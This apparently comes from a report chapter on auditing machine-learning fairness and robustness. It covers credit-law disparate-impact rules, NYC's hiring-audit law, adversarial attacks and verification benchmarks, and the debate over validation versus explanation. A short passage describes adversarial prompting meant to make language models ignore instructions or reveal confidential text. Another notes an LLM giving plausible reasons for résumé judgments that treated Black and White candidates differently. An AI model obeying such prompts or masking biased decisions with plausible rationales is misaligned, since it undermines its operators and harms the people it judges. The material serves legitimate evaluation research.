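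The speed depends on proving a narrower claim. The limit applies to the gap in average scores, and the loan model's gap in approvals is larger. It also holds only for populations that match the public statistics, and a lender's applicants may differ from the people a census counts. But Zhang and colleagues point out that a proof based on a particular dataset may not generalise either. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) judged six of nine published schemes at least partly vulnerable to certifying a property that fails on fresh data. They recommend using audit data that are independent of the model and its training.

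An auditor who accepts such a proof learns that the gap is within the limit, but learns nothing about the reasons for a decision, such as income or postcode. So auditors can verify a fairness property without explaining the model.

### The Apple Card inquiry

Regulators use more conventional methods to test fairness. In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had offered him a limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. Other couples reported similar cases, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation of Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions.

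The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) separates two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact arises when a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes for protected groups. The department checked the bank's policies and records for disparate treatment. To test for disparate impact, it used regression, a standard statistical technique, to compare women and men with similar credit characteristics in data from nearly 400,000 New York applicants. It found no violation of either kind.

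The department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. The bank identified the factors behind each decision, such as credit score, income and missed payments, and none was unlawful. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit files, for example because only one was named on the mortgage. These explanations resolved individual complaints, but they couldn't have cleared the bank of discrimination by themselves. Claude 4 Sonnet gave plausible reasons for its assessment of each résumé even when it treated Black and White candidates differently.

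The regression result depends on which characteristics the analyst holds fixed. In the loan model, applicants with the same income and postcode get the same decision, so a regression that includes both inputs shows no effect of group. A regression that includes only income shows the full 30-point gap. If postcode or a credit score carries the effects of past discrimination, including it removes the difference that the test was meant to detect. The department did not treat its result as proof that credit is fair in general, and it called unequal access to credit "a systemic problem in need of a remedy".

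The bank's decisions passed the fairness test, but the department criticised its transparency. The law required lenders to explain refusals but not low credit limits, and the department concluded that better explanations to customers could have reduced the confusion.

### Disparate impact in US credit law

A measured gap now has less legal force in US credit than it had during the Apple Card inquiry. Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex and certain other characteristics. The consumer advocacy group NCLC reports in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that Regulation B had contained an "effects test" since 1977. Under this test, a practice with a discriminatory effect could be illegal even without intent, unless the lender could justify it.

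On April 22, 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the regulation, removed the effects test. The agency's page on the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, states that the act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. The change took effect on July 21, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog.

Neutral criteria can still be illegal under the revised rule if they function as proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of favouring or harming a protected group, according to the text quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*. Under this wording, the loan model's 30-point gap is no longer enough to establish a violation. Someone would also have to show that the lender chose postcode to disadvantage group B. An attribution can show that postcode matters to the model, but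 not why the lender included it.

The rule faces two lawsuits. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened the first in May. Two of the four plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, are companies that help lenders detect discrimination in their models. The plaintiffs argue that the act's phrase "on the basis of" covers effects, because the Supreme Court has read similar words in employment law that way. The CFPB replies that the act lacks the language about effects found in other statutes. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court and thinks the CFPB may well win there. The second lawsuit is before a federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair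 Lending Protections* (2026) announced it on October 29.

Lenders still have reasons to measure gaps. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) notes that state laws on disparate impact and the Fair Housing Act, which applies to home loans, are unchanged. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* names California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules.

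### New York City's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires fairness tests for some hiring software. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes this law, Local Law 144, as one of the first in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithmic systems. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, employers that use an automated tool to evaluate candidates must commission an audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance.

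The audits report an impact ratio, which is each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The four-fifths test uses the same ratio, but the law sets no minimum. An employer whose tool had the loan model's ratio of 0.67 would comply by publishing that figure. The law relies on candidates, journalists and courts to react to it.

That can work only if employers publish the figures. The state comptroller's December 2025 audit found that the city often failed to notice when they didn't. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit called enforcement "ineffective". RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, says the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city's department had found one.

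The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, which the local blog 100percentbronx (2025) reposted. As a result, candidates often didn't know that software had screened them. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of the audit's recommendations. The findings concern enforcement and don't show whether the published ratios were accurate or the tools fair.

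### When nobody has recorded the groups

Every group measure requires knowing who belongs to which group, and organisations often lack this information. Regulation B, for example, generally forbids lenders from asking credit card applicants about their race or sex.

Paired tests avoid the problem because the tester assigns the characteristic. For real decisions, analysts often estimate each person's group. A common method for race in the United States, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. The CFPB has used a version of it to examine lenders. In its simplest form,

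P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 70% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and the other 30% to group A. The applicant also has an unfavoured postcode, as do 80% of group B and 20% of group A. The probability that the applicant belongs to group B is then (0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 90%.

How the auditor uses such probabilities can greatly change the result. Suppose the auditor of the loan model knows only postcodes. The auditor could assign everyone with a favoured postcode to group A and everyone else to group B. The lender approves all applicants with favoured postcodes and half of the rest, so the estimated gap would be 50 percentage points instead of 30. The estimate is too high because postcode affects both the lender's decision and the auditor's guess about each applicant's group.

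A better option is to count each person partly in both groups. Someone with a favoured postcode counts as 0.8 of a person in group A and 0.2 in group B, and the reverse applies to everyone else. The estimated approval rates are then

group A: 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

group B: 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%

These estimates are exactly right only because the lender treats both groups alike within each postcode. If a different lender approved everyone in group A and refused everyone in group B, the true gap would be 100 points, but the same method would estimate rates of 68% and 32%, a gap of 36 points. The method works well when a lender discriminates through a proxy that the auditor can observe, and badly when it discriminates directly by group. An auditor can check for this error by asking a sample of applicants to volunteer their group and comparing the estimated gap with the actual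 one, provided that the people who answer resemble those who don't.

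## How robustness is tested without explanations

Like group fairness, robustness can be measured from a model's answers alone. But it involves three questions, and each needs its own test data.

| Question | What the tester measures |
|---|---|
| Can someone deliberately alter an input to cause a wrong answer? | Share of test examples that the model gets right under every permitted change |
| Does accidental damage, such as blur or typing errors, cause wrong answers? | Average accuracy over a list of kinds of damage |
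| Does the model work on people or places unlike those in its training data? | Accuracy on examples from the new population |

Testers measure robustness to deliberate changes by the worst case, so they have to search for the most harmful change instead of drawing examples at random.

### Searching for attacks

An attack on an input x with the correct label y is a change δ that makes the model's error as large as possible within a limit ε:

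maximise loss(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The loss grows as the model gives the correct label less probability, and ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value. A common limit for small images is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on its scale of 0 to 255. A person would hardly notice such a change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for such a change:

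1. Start from a random point within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which each value should move to increase the loss.
3. Move every value a small step in that direction.
4. If a value has gone past the limit, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and start again from another random point if the model still answers correctly.

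A model might approve an applicant if 3x₁ − 2x₂ is above zero. An applicant with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4 scores 0.7 and is approved. The most harmful change lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by the full ε, which reduces the score by 5ε. With ε = 0.10, the score falls to 0.2 and the model still approves the applicant. With ε = 0.15, it falls to −0.05 and the model rejects the applicant. PGD always finds the worst change for a linear model because the most harmful direction is the same for every input. In a neural network, that direction changes as the input moves, so PGD can get stuck at a point where no small step does more harm, even though a more harmful change exists elsewhere.

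A failed attack doesn't show that the model is safe. On a given set of test images, the accuracy measured under an attack is never lower than the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

Some defences weaken attacks without making the model more robust. Suppose a developer rounds every input value to the nearest 0.1 before the model uses it. A tiny change to the input then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An attacker who tries different values can still push an input past a rounding point and change the answer. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports an automatic check that detected 11 of 12 set-ups known to mask gradients, but with so few set-ups the true detection rate could be from 64% to 100%.

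The most thorough test is an adaptive attack, which a researcher designs against one particular defence. Designing one takes a lot of time, and nobody can apply it uniformly to hundreds of models. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) instead introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that need no tuning. Some of the attacks follow gradients, but one, Square Attack, only queries the model's outputs, so masked gradients don't stop it. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

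An early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, from 2020, shows why a common test was necessary. It used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, and limited attacks to 8/255. An ordinary network classified 94.78% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 0.00% under attack. Four proposed defences, two of them from major conferences, scored below 2% under attack. AutoAttack can also miss some successful attacks. For several of the best models, the leaderboard listed a slightly lower figure from the developers' own attack, such as 65.87% instead of 65.88%.

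### Current results on RobustBench

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the leaderboard's results and added, for comparison, the accuracy of models not trained to resist attacks, which the leaderboard lacks. The table gives the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger ones in 1,000 classes.

| Images | Limit on the change | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary model on unaltered images |
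|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | 93.60% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total length 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per value | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 66% in 2020 to 75%. But changes that a person would hardly notice still turn the best model's correct answer into a wrong one on about 18% of the photographs, and on about 30% in CIFAR-100. Bunzel reports that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

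Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. Nearly all of these models use adversarial training. Across 186 such models, accuracy was on average 7.7 to 29.5 percentage points below that of the best ordinary model, depending on the category. Part of the gap exists because robust models often use older designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, the average gap was 3.5 to 17.5 points. For about half the models, Bunzel had to compare against a related design because no figure existed for the exact one.

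These figures depend on the limit and on how completely the tester runs the suite. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a small network trained against PGD on CIFAR-10 scored 46.95% under AutoAttack at the smallest of four limits and 11.48% at the largest. On CIFAR-100, a training method that needs less computation scored within about a point of PGD training at three limits but 0.00% at the fourth, where PGD training scored 4.13%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested on a fixed quarter of the images to save computing time, and its figures were about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. It also lists a different CIFAR-10 model as first, so a claim that a model leads the leaderboard should include a date and a score.

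### Proofs that no attack exists

Verification programs, which researchers also use to compute formal explanations, try to prove that no permitted change to the input alters the answer. They calculate limits on what each part of the network can output and use these to calculate limits on the final score.

For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs, a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x). Its score is 1.5 − a − b, and its answer changes if the score falls below zero. Each ReLU's output is between 0 and 1, so the score can't be lower than −0.5. This limit is correct but too loose to prove that the answer never changes, because it allows a and b to both be 1, which can't happen. The program therefore splits the problem at x = 0. If x ≥ 0, b is zero, and if x ≤ 0, a is zero. The score is at least 0.5 in both cases, so the answer never changes.

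This method is called branch and bound. Splitting can make it slow, because a network with n undecided units can require up to 2ⁿ cases, which is more than a billion when n is 30. Good programs calculate tight limits so that they rarely need to split.

An annual competition measures the progress of these programs. Each task consists of a network, a claim to check and a time limit. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 programs on 3,618 tasks covering 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%, proving the claim in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

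That percentage reflects the choice of tasks more than it reflects networks in general, because the people who propose the tasks choose networks and time limits that give programs some chance of solving them. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that tries one kind of attack and then one kind of bound without any splitting, solved 1,551 tasks, or 46%.

Network size is still a limit. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but it appeared in only 18 tasks, some of which allowed a change to just one pixel. Transformers, the design behind modern language models, are harder to verify. The competition's image transformer tasks used two networks, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, and allowed a change of only 1/255. Two other sets included larger networks with transformer parts, but these had at most five inputs. The corresponding sizes were the same in *The 6th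 International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025). Some tasks also cover very little of what happens in practice. One set tests slight movements of a robot's camera, with limits as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers accuracy further. Ladner and colleagues give results for six such networks, which a team at RWTH Aachen University trained with recent methods. For CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the best of them classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, and the program could prove 35.49% both correct and safe from attack. The RobustBench leader at the same limit classifies 75.28% correctly under AutoAttack, but that robustness is not proven. Developers who require proof therefore give up a lot of measured robustness.

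When the program runs out of time on some images, it can give only a range for robust accuracy. For a wider network with a limit of 2/255, it proved 60.28% of images safe and left 14.33% unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, so the true robust accuracy is between 60.28% and 74.61%.

Verification programs can also contain mistakes. The competition recorded 955 wrong or unsupported answers from one program, partly because of a late bug, 94 from the program in fourth place, and one from the winner. The organisers include tasks with known answers to catch such errors, and they eventually want each program to output a proof that others can check. Vibecheck, the program in second place, solved 3,108 tasks with no recorded errors. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

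### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for networks too large to verify. It makes many copies of the input, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each value, runs the original model on each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent answer.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the most frequent answer stays the same for any change whose total length is below

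R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here p_A is the probability of the most frequent answer, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared values. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two inverse normal values are 1.28 and −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

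The guarantee works because a slightly changed input produces almost the same collection of noisy copies as the original. The original model gives the same answer to the same copy whichever input produced it, so the shares of the answers can't change much. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, identifies the worst case. After a change of length r, the leading answer keeps a share of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), and the runner-up has at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). In the example, after a change of length 0.3, the leading answer keeps at least 75% and the runner-up has at most 25%. The guarantee ends at a length of 0.64, where both limits reach 50%.

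A change of length 0.64 is small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spreads the change evenly can move each value by about 3 of its 255 steps. Many ImageNet models use images with 150,528 values, and the same change spread evenly over one of these moves each value by less than half a step.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly, so the tester estimates it by sampling. The tester uses a small batch of noisy copies to identify the leading answer, then a larger batch to find a lower limit for its probability at a chosen confidence level. The runner-up's probability can't exceed 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Suppose the model gives the same answer for every noisy copy and the tester wants 99.9% confidence. With 100 copies, the lower limit for p_A is 0.933, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.75. With 100,000 copies, the limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 1.9. The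 guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty, and a large radius requires running the model many thousands of times for one answer.

The noise must also be random in the way the proof assumes. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) is about attacks on the program that generates the noise.

A larger σ extends the radius but makes the inputs harder to recognise. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) raised σ from 0.12 to 3.00 on CIFAR-10. The average radius for correctly classified images rose from 0.34 to 1.80, but the model classified fewer images correctly. As a multiple of σ, the average radius fell from about 2.8 to 0.6, because the answers became less unanimous as the noise increased.

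### Corrupted inputs

Most faulty inputs arise without an attacker. ImageNet-C, the best-known benchmark for this problem, applies 15 types of damage, such as noise, blur, fog and heavy compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The tester runs the model on all 75 versions of each photograph and averages the results. RobustBench also ranks models on corrupted images, because Croce and colleagues count such damage among the changes that should not alter a classifier's decision.

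An average score across types of damage can hide a serious weakness. A model that scores 80% on 14 types and 20% on fog averages 76%, which looks like a small loss. For a car's camera, the fog result is the one that matters, so a tester should report each type separately.

The same test works for a lender, which can add typing errors to old applications and count how many decisions change. In the loan model, mistyping a favoured postcode as an unfavoured one changes an approval to a refusal only if the applicant's income is low. If 2% of favoured postcodes are mistyped this way, the lender wrongly refuses 0.8% of group A and 0.2% of group B. The overall rate of changed decisions, 0.5%, would not show that these wrong refusals are four times as common in group A.

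### Changed populations

The direct way to test a model on a changed population is to use data from somewhere else. DeGrave and colleagues did this and found that COVID-19 models did much worse on X-rays from another country. The traffic-sign networks in one set of tasks at the 2026 verification competition show a milder version of the problem. Their developers trained them on German signs, then tested them on Belgian and Chinese photographs, using only categories that also exist in the German data.

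| Network | German signs | Belgian signs | Chinese signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 pixels | 96.45% | 88.17% | 81.50% |
| 48 × 48 pixels | 95.28% | 87.78% | 83.90% |

The first network's error rate rises from 3.6% in Germany to 18.5% in China. Even these figures may make the networks look more robust than they are. The developers say one design suits the German and Belgian signs and the other suits the Chinese ones, which suggests that the foreign photographs influenced the choice of design. A test site is independent only if nobody used its data to build or select the model.

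Lenders face a similar problem with time. If a lender mixes its loans from 2022 to 2025 and sets aside a random fifth for testing, the test loans come from the same years as the training loans. In an out-of-time test, the lender trains the model on loans from 2022 to 2024 and tests it on those from 2025, which is closer to how it will use the model. Borrowers need time to repay or default, though, so the newest usable loans may already be a year or two old.

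Testers can anticipate some changes without waiting for new data. Suppose 5% of approved high-income borrowers default and 20% of approved low-income borrowers do. If the two groups are equally common, the overall default rate is 12.5%, and if low-income borrowers become 70% of the total, it rises to 15.5%. The lender can calculate this rise in advance by giving more weight to its old low-income loans. But if the two groups stay equally common and a recession raises the default rate among high earners from 5% to 12%, the overall rate rises to 16%. Reweighting old loans can't predict that, because they contain no information about how high earners behave in a recession. An out-of-time test detects the change only if the test period included a recession.

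### Worst-group accuracy

A changed population often contains more of a group that was rare in the original data, so testers also measure accuracy in each group separately and report the lowest figure:

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all groups g, of accuracy in g

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 900 images from its main scanner and 100 from an older one, and the model correctly classifies 96% of the first set and 60% of the second. Overall accuracy is 92.4%, but a clinic that has only the older scanner would get 60%. The gap can be much larger when the model relies on a spurious signal, as Delzer and Bender's breast-tissue classifier did.

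Unlike an attack, this test needs no search, but someone must choose the groups to compare and label the test data by group. A group that nobody thought of, such as patients photographed with a ruler beside the skin, won't appear in the results.

The lowest group accuracy is also misleading when groups are small. If a model is truly 90% accurate for each of 20 groups of 50 people, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 82% by chance alone. Testers should therefore report an uncertainty interval for each group's accuracy, and check an alarming result on fresh data from the same group before changing the model.

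### Language models

An input to a language model is text, which has no natural equivalent of a small change in colour. Testers instead look for changes that keep the meaning, such as typing errors, synonyms or a different order of sentences, and measure how often the model's answer stays the same:

consistency = share of questions that receive the same answer in every wording

A consistency score depends on how many rewordings the tester tries. If a model kept its answer for 90% of questions under each rewording, and the failures were independent, it would keep its answer across ten rewordings for only 35% of questions. In practice, the same difficult questions tend to fail repeatedly, so the figure would be higher, but the score still means little without the number of rewordings. A consistent model can also be wrong, since one that answers "no" to every question is perfectly consistent.

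Verification programs have begun to address rewording for very small models. One of the competition's sets of tasks, safeNLP, uses sentences that a safety filter should recognise, such as certain medical questions, along with versions altered by changing characters, changing words or paraphrasing the whole sentence. Another model converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the program has to prove that the filter gives the right answer for every point in the smallest box containing all the versions of a sentence. The filters have about 4,000 parameters. The proof doesn't cover the model that converts sentences into numbers, or paraphrases that land outside the box.

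In adversarial prompting, a tester or another language model writes prompts intended to make the model ignore its instructions, reveal confidential text or produce something it should refuse. The usual measure is the share of attempts that succeed, but the number of attempts also matters. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. A tester who sees no failures in ten attempts has therefore learnt little about how the model would withstand a more persistent attacker.

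Ordinary context can also change a model's behaviour. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, the models became less fair when the prompt included the kind of text that employers would use. A test on a bare prompt would not have found this.

### Why one pass does not imply another

RobustBench's two CIFAR-10 categories define a small change differently, and each permits changes that the other forbids. One lets each of an image's 3,072 values move by up to 8/255, or about 0.031. Moving every value by that much gives a change with a total length of about 1.74, more than three times the other category's limit of 0.5. Under that second limit, an attacker can move a single value by 0.5, about 16 times what the first category allows. *Auto-ART* tested ten models and found a mean worst-case gap of 23.5 points between ways of measuring the size of a change.

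A model can resist every attack and still become less accurate when the population changes. A model that diagnoses every patient as healthy is 95% accurate at a hospital where 5% of patients are ill. No attack can change its answer, so it keeps that accuracy under attack, and a verification program would certify it as robust for any limit on the attack. At a hospital where 30% of patients are ill, its accuracy is 70%, and at both hospitals it misses everyone who needs treatment. By contrast, the ordinary network on the 2020 leaderboard was right on 94.78% of new photographs from the same collection, but on none of them under attack.

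Bunzel also cautions that the leaderboard figures might look different for corrupted images or changed data. A developer who reports that a model "is robust" should therefore name the changes, their size and the test. For example, a proof that no change of 1/255 alters a traffic-sign network's classification of a photograph of a German sign would not show whether the network is robust on Chinese signs.

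### When robustness conflicts with fairness

A robustness score is an average over test examples, so it can improve while some classes or groups fall behind. According to *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization* (2025), Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that adversarial training can raise average robustness while creating severe differences between classes in both accuracy and robustness. *GF-Score* (2026) credits Benz and colleagues with the first experimental evidence of this problem, which researchers now call robust fairness, and Xu and colleagues with formalising it.

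In an invented example, a model classifies each image by one number, answering "truck" if that number exceeds a threshold and "cat" otherwise. The number is 0 for all ten cat images, 1 for four truck images and 3 for the other six. An attacker can change any image's number by up to 1.2.

| Threshold | Cats, unaltered | Trucks, unaltered | Cats, attacked | Trucks, attacked | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
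| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 80% |

Ordinary training can produce a threshold of 0.5, which makes no mistakes on unaltered images. Adversarial training has to produce one between 1.2 and 1.8, because only those thresholds protect all the cats and the six distant trucks. Average accuracy under attack rises from 30% to 80%, but only the cats are better protected, and the model now misclassifies four trucks even without an attack.

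In line with this example, Ma and colleagues found in 2022 that training against larger changes produces larger differences between classes. Their remedy is a training loss that penalizes unequal risk between classes. Others give more weight to classes that do badly, or vary the strength of the training attacks by class, as *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) describes. Another approach is to train directly for the class with the lowest robust accuracy. These methods change which classes do worse under robust training, but none removes the conflict in the example, where no threshold protects all the trucks without exposing the cats.

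The cause is also not fully understood. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports that the classes' robust accuracies fall into two clusters but leaves the reason for future work.

Most of these remedies apply during training, so they don't help someone who has to judge a finished model. *GF-Score* proposes a way to estimate robustness for each class in any trained model, without retraining or attacking it.

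Much of this research compares classes such as cats and trucks, where unequal robustness is not discrimination. But the same mechanism could harm people if one group's cases lie closer to the model's decision boundary. A face-recognition system that resists attacks well on average might fail far more often for people with darker skin. A tester can check for this by running AutoAttack on each group's images separately and comparing the results. The only addition to the usual test is a record of each person's group.

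## Development practice and the case for validation

Auditors can measure a model's fairness and robustness from its answers without knowing the reasons for them. Several scholars of medicine and law conclude that regulators should judge models by such measurements and stop asking for explanations. They want developers to rely on validation, which means gathering evidence through testing and review that a model works for its intended use.

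### The argument from medicine

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, compare medical AI with acetaminophen (paracetamol). Scientists have competing explanations of how the drug works, but doctors prescribe it with confidence because many randomised trials have shown that it is safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues want developers to test AI systems on as many different populations as possible, and to show that patients benefit and that marginalised groups do not bear more of the harm. They consider this a more direct way to reach the goals people associate with explanations, and caution against making explainability a condition of clinical use.

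Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes the reasoning as a consistency argument. If medicine holds AI to the same standards of evidence as other treatments, it has to tolerate some opacity in AI, because it already does so with other treatments. For example, doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked.

Medicine also has treatments that came with a convincing explanation but did not work as claimed. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed this theory was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. They developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group.

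Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* that post hoc explanations may not give the actual reasons for a prediction, so doctors who read them can acquire "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they know how the system works, and may become overconfident. A rule that allowed only explainable devices would also push developers away from complex models in fields such as image recognition and genetics, where those models tend to be most accurate.

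Babic and colleagues want the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to ask how a device performs when its intended users operate it, and to require well-designed clinical trials for at least some higher-risk devices. Such trials can measure whether a device helps patients as well as whether it is accurate. Suppose doctors find 75 of every 100 tumours on their own and a model finds 85. If the ten extra tumours grow too slowly to cause harm, the model is more accurate but patients don't benefit. A trial that randomly assigns patients to doctors with or without the model, and then compares how long the patients live, would show this, but a test on stored images would not.

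### How much validation takes place

Few medical AI systems have evidence of this kind. The blog post *AI in Medicine* (2025) cites a systematic review that found only 86 randomised trials in the field, more than two-thirds of which were too small or had questionable methods. According to Genin and Grote's *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI*, most studies of medical AI analyse existing data outside the clinic and measure substitutes for the outcomes that matter to patients. In 2021 Babic and colleagues noted that the FDA had cleared most AI devices through a route that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, usually without a trial. Most current systems have nothing like acetaminophen's record, so the comparison with that drug describes what medical AI could become.

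Trials have limits even when developers run them. In *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022) point out that trials are slow and expensive, often enrol people who differ from the patients doctors treat, and can quickly go out of date. They agree that explanations can't replace trials, but argue that medicine can use both.

Sample size also makes robustness and fairness hard to test. Suppose a tool reduces the share of patients with complications from 10% to 8%. A trial needs about 3,200 patients with the tool and 3,200 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If one ethnic group makes up a tenth of the patients, only about 320 of them would be on each side. To have the same chance of detecting the benefit within that group, the trial would need about 32,000 patients on each side. Rare failures are also hard to detect. If the tool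 causes a serious error in one patient out of 2,000, a trial with 1,000 patients using it has only a 39% chance of seeing even one.

These are reasons not to treat a successful trial as final, but they don't make explanations more accurate. Someone who wants explanations to fill the gap still has to show that they can.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shares the distrust of post hoc explanations but concludes instead that developers should build models people can follow in the first place, because explaining black boxes perpetuates bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same case and criticizes most people who use machine learning for never trying to build an interpretable model. It also expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require a black box.

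Rudin proposes a rule for certain high-stakes decisions: nobody may use a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. In *The AI/ML Wars* (2022), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo replies that someone would have to specify how to establish equal performance. Suppose that a black box detects 90% of 1,000 ill patients and an interpretable model detects 88% of another 1,000. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, so a vendor could claim that the models perform equally and a competitor could dispute this. In a screening programme for 100,000 people of whom 1% are ill, a true difference of 2 points would mean 20 more missed cases.

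Mayo also questions whether interpretability would have prevented the failures that Rudin lists, which include pollution models that rated dangerous air as safe. As Mayo understands these cases, many of the models were opaque because companies kept them secret, not because they were too complex to follow. She recalls that researchers at Duke University used an unvalidated model to choose chemotherapy for breast cancer patients. The model probably was not a black box in the usual sense, but its developers had left out data that did not fit its predictions.

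The loan model supports Mayo's point because it is fully interpretable and still has a 30-point gap in approval rates. Interpretability makes faults easier to find and correct, but someone still has to look for them. Rudin's rule adds to validation instead of replacing it, because applying it requires measuring both models.

Her case is strongest where simple models lose little accuracy. Babic and colleagues accept that this is often true of structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a small set of medical records, and Cinà and colleagues cite an interpretable stroke predictor that matched the most accurate machine-learning methods. When a model allocates a scarce treatment, such as a limited number of dialysis machines, Babic and colleagues prefer an interpretable one even if it is somewhat less accurate, because they think the allocation procedure should be clear in advance.

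### Failures that nobody thought to test

Doshi-Velez and Kim begin their argument for explanation by noting that any list of tests has gaps. In a well-known example, Caruana and colleagues (2015) worked on predicting which pneumonia patients would die, and the data suggested that patients with asthma were at lower risk than others. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. A hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have discharged patients who needed urgent treatment. Caruana and colleagues preferred a model they could read and correct over a more accurate neural network.

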